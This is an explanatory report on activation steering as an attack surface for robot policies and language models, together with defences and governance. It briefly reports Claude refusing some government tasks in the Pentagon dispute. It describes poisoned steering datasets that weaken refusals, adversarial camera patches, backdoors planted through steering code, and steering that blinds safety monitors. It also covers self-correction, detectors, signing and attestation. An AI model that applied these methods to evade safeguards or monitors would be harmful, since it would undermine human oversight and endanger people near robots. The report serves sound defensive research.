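An attacker may not need to break into a robot if its operator installs a corrupted steering vector. People already share steering vectors for language models, along with the example texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to those texts can turn a harmless vector into a jailbreak. The attacker needs a copy of the target model, which is easy to get for open models, and a victim who downloads the altered dataset.

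The team altered 4% to 6% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in datasets meant to make a model write in Spanish, French, lowercase or bold, mostly by swapping in near-synonyms such as "concise" for "short". They tested the resulting vectors on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean ones. The altered vectors still produced the advertised style. In six of the eight combinations of model and style, the effect stayed within seven points of the clean vector's, and in the other two it became slightly stronger or stayed similar.

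Suppose the supplier also provides a certificate that lets the buyer recompute the vector from the texts and check that it matches. It will match, because the supplier did compute it from those texts. A simplified example with two dimensions shows the problem. Let the first number measure how strongly a vector produces lowercase text, and the second how strongly it weakens refusals:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{poisoned}} = (0.8,\ 0.6).$$

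Anyone who repeats the calculation on the altered texts gets $(0.8, 0.6)$ again, so the certificate is valid. The two vectors even have the same length. Checking the certificate would reveal whether a supplier had swapped in a different vector afterwards, but not whether someone chose the texts to weaken refusals.

Reading the texts doesn't help much either, because the substitutions look natural. Testing the vector on harmless prompts also doesn't help much, because it works as advertised on those. A buyer who tried some harmful prompts would be more likely to notice the tampering.

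The defence that worked best removes the vector's component along the direction that weakens refusals. In the example, this turns $(0.8, 0.6)$ into $(0.8, 0)$. In the experiments, it closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors without harming the advertised effect. In the worst case, where the poisoned vector reached 55%, closing that much of the gap would bring the rate down to about 13%. Some of the gap may remain because refusal depends on more than one direction, as several studies cited by Li and colleagues argue.

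Nobody appears to have poisoned a robot's steering data, but an attacker could try it in several places. The harm weights in SAFE-Dict are the simplest target. In the earlier example of a gasoline can and a lit stove, a supplier who set gasoline's weight to zero would cut the harm score from 1.02 to 0.30, too low to trigger an edit. A careful operator would catch this by reading the list of 128 concepts, but changes to the sentences behind each concept would be harder to notice.

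COAST can learn from as few as 15 labelled runs, so one mislabelled run could make up about 7% of its data. The effect of such an error is unknown.

The defence used for language models has no obvious equivalent here, because researchers haven't identified a refusal direction in a VLA that an operator could protect. An operator could instead collect the example runs on their own robot and test the edit on tasks other than the intended one, with people and hazards in the simulation.

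### Attackers who can only change what the camera sees

An attacker without write access can still disturb a robot's activations, because camera input passes through them. Half of the 58 attack records in the survey by Liu and colleagues involve cameras or other sensors.

In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed an image patch to disturb the activations that most affect a robot's movements. They needed the model's weights to design the patch, but during the attack they changed only the image. The patch covered about 5% of the main camera view. On a policy called FastWAM, it cut the success rate on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks from 92.4% to zero across 500 runs. Patches made the same way for two other policies reduced success much less, from 92.4% to 87.2% for LingBot-VA and from 96.8% to 89.2% for Cosmos Policy.

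Those policies are world action models, which are built on video-generating networks, and the part that produces movements reads the image through attention. Each image token $j$ has a key, which helps to decide how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the content it passes on. The action part receives the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_j A_j V_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is the attention on token $j$ and $V_j$ is its value. Suppose a patch changes one value by 10, but the token gets only 1% of the attention. The result moves by 0.1. If the patch changes another value by just 1 and that token gets 60% of the attention, the result moves by 0.6. The smaller internal disturbance has six times the effect.

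Across FastWAM's 30 layers, the size of the disturbance was only loosely related to the damage, with rank correlations of 0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values. With a patch aimed at the three layers with the largest disturbances, the robot still succeeded in 47.5% of runs. Choosing layers by how much of the disturbance reached the action part cut success to 1.5%. Adding targets could also weaken the attack. At layer 20, a patch that targeted only the keys reduced success to zero, but one that targeted both keys and values left it at 91.5%.

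The size of an activation edit is probably a poor guide to its effect, because a large edit may do nothing if it doesn't influence the part of the model that produces actions, while a small one may stop the robot.

The team also tested the attack on a physical AgileX Piper arm running a version of FastWAM trained for that arm. With the stronger patch, the robot failed all ten trials on each of three tasks. But the researchers added the patch to the camera image digitally. A real attacker would need access to the video feed to do the same, or a printed patch that still works as the angle and lighting change. The team didn't train its patch to withstand such changes.

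As a defence, Wu and colleagues reduced unusually strong attention and unusually large contributions in five layers. Task success under attack rose from 1.3% to 87.5%, and success without a patch stayed at 93.5%. The defence is itself a form of activation editing, and the choice of layers was critical, since applying it to all 30 layers cut success without a patch to 53%. They tested only patches made without the defence in mind, so an attacker who designs a patch to get around it might do better.

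Patches could also give an outsider more specific control. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to drive a robot towards movements the attacker chooses. In one version, the attacker observes only the actions the model outputs and doesn't need its weights. If such patches work reliably outside the laboratory, an attacker could get much of the control that steering offers without breaking into the robot.

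### How hard is write access to get?

Two recent security flaws suggest that a determined attacker could get deep access to some robots.

The first flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on 20 September 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official record of the flaw, an attacker could use it to run commands as root, the account with full control of the computer. The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, but an infected robot could find and infect others nearby. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519* lists switching Bluetooth off as a stopgap.

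The second flaw is in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, which is closer to the software that steering researchers use. LeRobot can run the policy on one computer, the policy server, and send the movements over a network to the computer controlling the robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 accepted data over this connection without checking who had sent it, in a format that can contain hidden commands. Anyone who could reach either computer over the network could run their own code on it.

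The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that the project has nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The GCVE (2026) record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a working demonstration of the attack exists and that attackers could automate it.

Neither disclosure mentions activations, but LeRobot computes them on the policy server, so an attacker who can run code there could presumably change them. The Unitree flaw would allow this only if the robot runs a neural policy on its own computer. If the policy runs elsewhere, an attacker with access to the robot could still falsify the images it sends or the movement commands it receives.

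### What does steering add for someone already inside?

Activation steering would probably add little to an attack that uses either flaw. An attacker with root access to a robot can already send commands to its motors, and one on the policy server can replace the movements that the server sends out. Both methods are more direct than searching for an edit that makes a network of several billion parameters misbehave in the way the attacker wants.

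| What the attacker controls | Simplest attack without steering | What steering adds |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own computer | Command the motors | Use of the policy's skills, and some concealment |
| The policy server | Replace the movements or the instruction | Some concealment |
| Memory faults only | Flip bits in the weights | Little, since the edit soon disappears |
| Only a steering setting, vector or dataset | None | The whole attack |

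The policy's skills are useful to an attacker because tasks like picking up a knife from a cluttered counter take vision and coordination that are hard to program from scratch. But an attacker inside the system can usually use those skills by changing the instruction to "pick up the knife", which a VLA is unlikely to refuse. Steering is useful mainly when the policy doesn't follow a new instruction, which often happens partway through a task.

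Concealment is a better reason for an attacker to use steering. A steering edit changes neither the logged instruction nor the weights, so checking them would not reveal it, though monitoring software might detect it in the activations. A mild edit could also look like ordinary unreliability. Suppose a policy normally succeeds in 71% of runs and an attacker lowers this to 60%. Over 20 runs, the expected number of successes falls from 14.2 to 12, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Concealment could help an attacker who wants to sabotage a competitor's production line, but it would matter less to someone who wants to injure a person once.

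In the last row of the table, steering creates a new danger. Suppose a company gives its floor staff a control panel with sliders that use activation steering to adjust a robot's speed, height and caution. Someone who steals a staff login can't command the motors, change the weights or install software, but they can move the sliders to the strongest setting. A strong enough clamp can make a policy fail almost every task. The simplest protection is a fixed limit on steering strength that the panel can't override, based on tests of that particular policy.

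## Can tampering with activations be detected or resisted?

A model that resisted every edit to its activations would protect a robot from an intruder, but it would also resist an operator trying to override it. An activation doesn't record who changed it. Detection avoids part of this problem because a person or other software can decide how to respond to an alarm.

Researchers have tested whether language models can resist or notice steering, but apparently no one has tested this in robot policies. The detectors built for robots look for backdoors, and their developers haven't tested them on direct edits to activations.

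### Language models that correct themselves

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered five language models towards unrelated topics while the models answered 38 "explain how" questions. They added a sparse-autoencoder feature at every token and set its strength so that first answers averaged about 30 out of 100. Another model graded the responses and counted a new attempt only when the text openly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

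With the steering still on, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. In one example, a feature for body positions made Llama explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

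Several controls support the result:

- **No steering.** None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a second attempt, so the steering caused the restarts.
- **Disabled features.** The team found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Disabling them cut the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling 26 random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful corrections.
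- **New questions.** On 20 questions that the team hadn't used to find the features, disabling them cut successful corrections by 30% to 45%.
- **Other vectors.** Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar correction rate, 3.6%.

Another control suggests that reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, without detecting the edit. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginning of an off-topic response as if it had written it. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections worked. Steering made recovery harder. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those corrections worked.

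The model's ability to stay on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. Steered text scored an average of 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when the model had just corrected itself. Having on-topic text to build on explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, if the 447 corrections in this test included only successful ones.

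Self-correction is a weak defence. Even when the prompt told Llama to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, it successfully corrected only 14.8% of responses. That figure leaves out any cases where the model recovered without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, and they warn that stronger resistance could also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

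### Noticing an edit without resisting it

A model that reported edits without resisting them would seem to avoid the dilemma. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. They then tested the models on 121 concepts missing from the training data.

The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of edits and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. In the main test, none of the seven models reported an edit on unedited inputs. Gemma 2 9B did so 4% to 6% of the time in a later test that varied the edit's position in the prompt.

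The trained models were nonetheless easier to steer. The researchers asked five of them 150 factual questions while adding vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than before training. The table shows percentages, with small rounding differences.

| Model | Edits detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before | Steered to the wrong answer, after |
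|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two main explanations. The first is that the training taught the models to report an edit, but not to use that information to cancel the edit's effect on the answer. The second is that the training damaged other abilities. After training, with no steering applied, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, and Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

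Part of the increase also comes from the scoring. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the targeted wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent, so more of their answers counted as the targeted one. The table therefore overstates the original models' useful resistance to steering.

The trained models detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those made with the training method, but their detection rate fell to between 0% and 9% for vectors made in several other ways. Gemma ignored random vectors 94% of the time because it was trained to treat them as harmless noise. But Korznikov and colleagues showed that random vectors can weaken a chatbot's refusals, so a model trained this way could miss a harmful edit.

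Most VLAs cannot report tampering because they output only movements. A developer could add an alarm output, but an intruder with write access could try to edit that too.

### Would a robot policy push back?

A robot could correct for an edit without being aware of it. Llama started over after reading its own off-topic text, and a robot similarly sees the result of each movement in the next camera image. No published test appears to have measured this effect for activation edits, so what follows is inference.

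Suppose a policy moves the gripper towards a cup at a speed proportional to the remaining distance $x$, and an edit adds a constant push $d$ in the opposite direction:

$$\dot x = -kx + d .$$

With $k = 2$ per second and a push of $d = 10$ centimetres per second, the gripper settles $x = d/k = 5$ centimetres from the cup, where its correction cancels the push. Feedback from new images limits the error here but doesn't eliminate it. Without new images, the push would keep adding to the error.

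Feedback can correct for an edit only if the edit leaves the policy's goal and its reading of the image intact. If an edit changes the goal, feedback helps the robot reach the wrong goal. If it replaces information about the scene, the robot may not correct its movement at all. For example, the arm that Grant and colleagues steered with recorded activations kept reaching for the object's old position.

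*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a test in which a person took a green block out of the blue bin where the robot had put it. The unmodified policy picked the block up again but wrongly put it in the orange bin. The test shows that a policy can respond to a changed scene, but not how it would respond to a changed activation.

Any such correction would also counteract the operator's own steering. It might partly explain why moderate clamping barely changed the height of OpenVLA's gripper. Researchers could check by running the steered policy first on recorded images and then with the robot acting on its outputs. If the edit shifts the commands on recorded images but hardly changes the robot's path, the policy is probably correcting for it.

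### TrustVLA: finding and covering a trigger

To detect backdoors in robot policies, *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small part of the image that causes abnormal activations, then paints over it.

The method first measures how strongly each token's activations point to words in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, it passes the activations through the model's output layer, which gives a score for every word. If $V$ is the number of words and $E$ is the sum of the exponentials of their scores, the uncertainty is

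$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V} .$$

In normal operation, $u$ varies across the image. In the backdoored policies that Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger made $u$ unusually uniform in the later layers. The software combines this uniformity with related measurements into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.

The software then looks for image regions that receive relatively more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole. It covers each candidate region in turn, up to about 6% of the image, and checks whether the score returns to normal. If covering a region works, the software fills it in to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region works, the software is meant to stop the robot.

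In simulation with OpenVLA, the method detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with a trigger from the BadVLA attack and all 2,000 with one from the INFUSE attack. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Every triggered run failed without the defence, but success ranged from 84.0% to 97.6% with it, depending on the attack and task suite.

Monitoring added an average of about 6 to 21 milliseconds per policy call on clean runs and 16 to 50 milliseconds on triggered runs. Only 3% to 8% of the calls on triggered runs included a search for the trigger, so each search must add roughly 0.4 seconds to a call. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 10 centimetres in that time unless other software held it still.

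With a purple block as the trigger, a physical arm running $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised the successes to 15 and 24, close to the 17 and 28 that the same policy achieved without the trigger.

Fu and colleagues don't claim that TrustVLA protects against triggers spread across the whole image or expressed in words. When they tested it against a backdoor trained to keep the activations looking normal, it still detected all 50 triggered runs in each of two settings, though a more determined attacker might evade it.

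### TMT: detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

A new task also changes a policy's activations, so a detector trained on familiar tasks could mistake it for an attack. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector designed for this problem. It has two parts, both trained only on runs without a trigger:

- **Input check.** A small network learns what the tokens entering the backbone normally look like, given those from the previous policy call. Tokens that don't fit the pattern get a high score.
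- **Layer check.** Another network learns to predict how each layer normally changes the activations. A large prediction error gets a high score.

An alarm goes off if either score passes its threshold. The layer check monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers during normal use. TMT can choose this pair only after both checks confirm that a suspicious run on a familiar task is abnormal. It then picks the pair with the most unusual error.

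The researchers trained TMT on three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested it on other tasks in the suite, using backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT. They also tested their own adaptation of TrustVLA. Detection and false-alarm rates are percentages of runs, and delay is the average number of policy calls between the trigger and the alarm.

| Attack and its effect | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TMT: delay | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
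|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, disrupts the task | 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 |
| GoBA, redirects the robot to another object | 83.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 50.9 |
| DropVLA, opens the gripper | 73.6 | 0 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

TrustVLA also did badly on the last two attacks when the researchers calibrated it on all the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks don't fully explain its poor results. DropVLA's trigger includes a word in the instruction, which is outside TrustVLA's scope. But GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which Fu and colleagues do intend TrustVLA to cover, and TrustVLA fails on it despite working almost perfectly on two other attacks.

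TMT's delay could matter most for DropVLA. On a robot that calls its policy every half second, a delay of 5.7 calls lasts nearly three seconds, and the robot could drop a bottle in that time.

Another weakness is that TMT needs a first confirmed incident before it can choose which layers to monitor. Until then, it relies on the input check alone, which caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on the unfamiliar tasks. It would therefore miss most of these attacks on new tasks.

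The researchers also tested GoBA on a physical arm, where an aubergine on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. On two unfamiliar tasks, TMT caught every triggered run with no false alarms. A simpler detector that used only the robot's physical state did equally well, but it had caught just 0.6% of GoBA runs in simulation, so the hardware test may have been fairly easy.

### Would either detector notice a direct edit?

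Neither team tested this, but the designs give some indication. In their theoretical analysis, Fu and colleagues treat a trigger as adding one shared direction to the activations of many image tokens. A steering vector added to those tokens would do the same, so a strong edit to the backbone could well set off TrustVLA's alarm. Covering parts of the image wouldn't remove the edit, so the system should stop the robot. It might also stop the robot when the operator was steering, unless someone had recalibrated it with that edit switched on.

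TMT's input check reads tokens before they enter the backbone, so it would miss an edit made after that point, at least until the robot's movements changed the camera image. The layer check should detect a large edit between the two layers it monitors, but it could miss an edit elsewhere. Both detectors read the backbone, so neither would directly detect an edit to a separate action expert. Grant and colleagues made such an edit to switch a physical robot arm to another task.

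*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more suitable detector, though for models that don't control robots. In the attack it studies, code hidden in a model adds a steering vector when a certain word appears. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of neighbouring layers and flags patterns unlike those from clean inputs.

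A toy example shows why strong edits are easier to catch. If the activations normally go from $(10, 0)$ at one layer to $(10, 1)$ at the next, their cosine similarity is 0.995. Adding $(0, 5)$ at the second layer reduces it to 0.857, but adding $(0, 0.5)$ reduces it only to 0.989, which could pass for ordinary variation.

Tampering is easier to detect if the defender knows which activation direction to monitor. *SteeringFrames* (2026) steers a vision-language model by adding trained frames to its input images. A monitor for the direction a frame was trained on detected the frame on 91% to 100% of prompts, with 5% false alarms. Monitors for random directions typically detected it on 6% to 49% of prompts, depending on the frame. An operator could monitor for known dangerous edits this way, but an intruder could choose another direction.

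A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be far too high for a robot. If the policy ran twice a second and each call had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the robot would stop about once every ten seconds.

Steering can also prevent a safety monitor from detecting harm. In the same study, a direction associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the separation was close to chance with a frame that encouraged compliance. An intruder might similarly be able to lower the harm score that a method like SAFE-Dict computes from a robot's activations.

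### Checks outside the network

Software and hardware around the policy can check whether someone authorised a change, which the network can't do. They can therefore block an intruder's edit while allowing an operator's.

**Software signing** is the simplest check. The developer signs each file with a private key, and the robot's computer verifies the signature before loading the file. This would catch an intruder who replaced the policy's code, weights or a stored steering vector. It would miss changes made in memory after loading, as well as any harmful file the developer had signed, such as a vector from a poisoned dataset.

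Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries and found no digital signatures or file-integrity checks in any of them. To demonstrate the risk, they built a plug-in that made five chatbots refuse more harmful requests, as advertised, but also promote a chosen brand. Checking the models' weights wouldn't detect the plug-in, because it doesn't change them.

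Reading the code doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Briglia and colleagues hid steering code in the files for two models and gave the files to 14 machine-learning practitioners. Nobody raised a security concern at first. After the practitioners were warned that the files might contain a backdoor, one person found it in one model, and nobody found it in the other.

**Protected memory** could stop an intruder with root access from editing a running policy's activations from outside the program. Some processors can isolate a program's memory so that other software, including the operating system, can't read or change it. If the policy runs on a graphics card, that card's memory needs protection too. This wouldn't help against an attacker who uses a steering control that the program provides or exploits a flaw in the program itself, as might be possible with the LeRobot flaw.

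**Attestation** lets another computer check what software the robot has loaded. A security chip or processor records a fingerprint of the software and signs it, along with a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old report. A separate safety controller could keep the motors off unless the fingerprint matched an approved version. This would catch a steering hook that an intruder added to the software before it was measured. A report made at startup would miss later edits, and a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved software is safe.

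**Comparison with an unedited copy** is the only one of the four methods that checks the robot's movement commands. A second computer runs an unedited copy of the policy on the same images and instructions, and software compares the two outputs before the robot moves. This would catch any edit that changed the commands by more than ordinary rounding error, whether the intruder changed the activations, the weights or the steering code. It could also reveal mild sabotage, which is hard to tell from bad luck by counting failed tasks.

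For a fair comparison, policies like $\pi_0$ must start from the same random noise on both computers, and when the operator steers the robot, the second computer must apply the same approved edit. The intruder must also be unable to reach the second copy or the software that compares them. Even then, the check would miss a backdoor already in both copies and falsified camera images, since both copies would receive the same images.

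Running every action chunk twice doubles the compute, so an operator might rerun only a random 10% of chunks and compare the results. An edit that changed every chunk would then have a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance of going undetected for ten chunks, and about a 4% chance for thirty, which take 15 seconds at two chunks per second. Spot checks could therefore expose sustained sabotage of a production line, but they would usually miss an edit that lasted just long enough to open the gripper.

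## Who should control access to a robot's activations?

A signature or a comparison with an unedited copy can show whether an edit to a robot's activations has been approved, but someone still has to decide who may approve it. Dividing control is probably safest. The manufacturer would test edits, the owner would choose which of them to install, and the people working beside the robot could switch on only the installed edits. Nobody, especially a remote user, would have unrestricted write access to a robot in use. European law already supports parts of this arrangement, although it was not written for activation steering.

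### What European law already requires

The clearest duties come from the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Robots placed on the EU market before then must comply with a 2006 directive instead. The regulation excludes most household appliances, so a home robot classed as an excluded appliance would fall under other EU product laws.

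Manufacturers have to take proportionate measures to protect a machine's safety against malicious third parties. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* interprets this to mean, in practice, that a cyberattack must not make a machine start moving unexpectedly or disable its safety features. The regulation doesn't specify how to achieve this, so Euronorm points manufacturers to two technical standards, EN 50742 and IEC 62443-4-2.

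A VLA could hardly meet that requirement alone, because changing a single activation can disrupt the model. The manufacturer would have to protect the computer that runs it and use a separate controller to limit what the arm can do.

The regulation also treats software as a product in its own right, called a safety component, if it performs a safety function and a company sells it separately. A company that sold SAFE-Dict as an add-on for blocking dangerous tasks could be selling a safety component. An add-on that only made a robot's movements smoother would probably not count as one.

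According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry, systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" face a stricter check. They need validation by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The rule is aimed at machine learning that performs safety functions. A fixed steering vector on a frozen policy doesn't evolve after installation, so it may fall outside the rule. A controller that kept learning which edits to apply would fit the rule much better, if the manufacturer relied on it for safety.

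Two other EU laws overlap with this one. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties for manufacturers under the act start on 11 December 2027. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI built into products were originally due in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to August 2028. The 2025 edition of the ISO 10218 standard includes cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect an industrial robot's safety.

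The United States has no close equivalent to the Machinery Regulation. Federal law gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, so an employer who steers a robot badly could be in breach. But no federal agency approves such edits to an ordinary factory robot in advance.

### Does adding a steering vector count as a substantial modification?

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that someone substantially modifies after sale needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the safety requirements. According to the regulation's preamble, a physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the robot then needs significant new protective measures.

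Adding a steering vector is clearly a digital change. The other conditions depend on the robot and the edit, as in these invented cases:

| Change | Did the manufacturer plan for it? | Does it add risk? | Does the robot need new protection? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator moves a built-in speed slider within its tested range | Yes | Already assessed | No | No |
| An owner adds a "slow" vector to an arm with an independent speed limit | No | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
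| An owner adds a "slow" vector to an arm with no such limit | No | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
| An owner adds a "fast" vector, and the site now needs a light curtain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khayatan and colleagues found that an edit meant to slow a robot arm can speed it up, so even an edit intended to slow a robot could add risk. An independent speed limit would contain that error. If the robot lacks one, the owner might have to add it, and the need for a new protective measure is part of what makes a modification substantial.

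The manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the edits that customers may use, testing them at set strengths, and including them in its risk assessment. That assessment should already cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees and any intended change in the machine's behavior. Approving "any steering vector" in the manual would be unwise, because the manufacturer would then have planned for edits that it had never tested.

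Whoever substantially modifies a robot has a duty to reassess it. Suppose a supplier computes a vector, a warehouse owner installs it, and a shift worker switches it on. The duty probably falls on the owner, since installing the vector changed the robot. But the owner may have no access to the policy's training data and no staff who can interpret activations. A sensible owner would therefore refuse a vector that came without the manufacturer's test results for that exact policy.

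If the robot is part of a larger assembly, such as a packing line, a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on machines the edit doesn't affect. But working out which machines it affects could take some care, because the European Union also wants risk assessments to cover interactions between machines. For example, if the edit slows the robot's arm, boxes may pile up on a conveyor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

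European product law mostly concerns safety. A US dispute over Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, raised the separate problem that a customer may fear the supplier's control as much as an intruder's. The dispute did not involve activation steering or a robot's activations.

The US Department of Defense had used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

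In March 2026, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A department memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer also told the court Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the department was doing.

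Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected the first designation. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed models. The company couldn't view the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change a model's behavior, it had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two contested restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

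By then, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and relied mainly on a loss of trust. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had not followed the required procedures.

In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority focused on the control Anthropic has before delivery, when it trains restrictions into Claude. It found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

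Lin had given similar incidents less weight. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to resolve the problem. Before the designation, Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the use of its tools in the military operation.

The two rulings therefore disagree more about the law than the technology. Anthropic can shape a model in training and still have no access to it after delivery. Whether shaping a model in training is a supply-chain risk depends on how one reads the statute, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it or deny its use.

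CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, reports that the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct counts regardless of its motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

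Morse (2026) notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What remote write access would change

A manufacturer with remote write access to a robot's activations would have a power that Anthropic could show it lacked. The manufacturer could change how a customer's robot behaves mid-task, without training a new model or having the customer test the change first. The customer would have to trust the manufacturer, its employees and its computer security for as long as the robot was in use.

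The manufacturer has its own reasons to decline access to the activations of the robots it has sold. It can't misuse access it doesn't have, and a government or a blackmailer can't force it to. An intruder who breaks into its offices can't reach all of those robots from there.

Giving up remote access wouldn't remove every objection. For example, a federal agency might want a manufacturer to remove a permanent edit that prevents a robot from pointing a tool at a person. If the statute covers the robot's software, the agency could cite the D.C. Circuit's reading that openly declared limits can still be a supply-chain risk. But such a limit wouldn't necessarily justify an exclusion, because the law concerns national security in federal purchasing and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one decision with its own facts.

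The Pentagon's procedure for new versions of Claude would also suit steering vectors. The manufacturer would deliver a vector as a fixed file, and the customer would test it, approve it and control it afterwards. Any later improvement would come as a new file and be tested again. This is slower than remote editing, but operators should use the emergency stop when a robot needs a change within seconds.

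### Five possible holders

**The manufacturer** knows the policy best and can see failures across many robots. If an edit makes one customer's robot arm drop bottles, the manufacturer can warn other customers. It could also abuse its access, for example by slowing a customer's robots during a payment dispute or selling the removal of a limit as an upgrade. Its interests conflict with the owner's whenever the owner wants to use the robot in a way the manufacturer dislikes.

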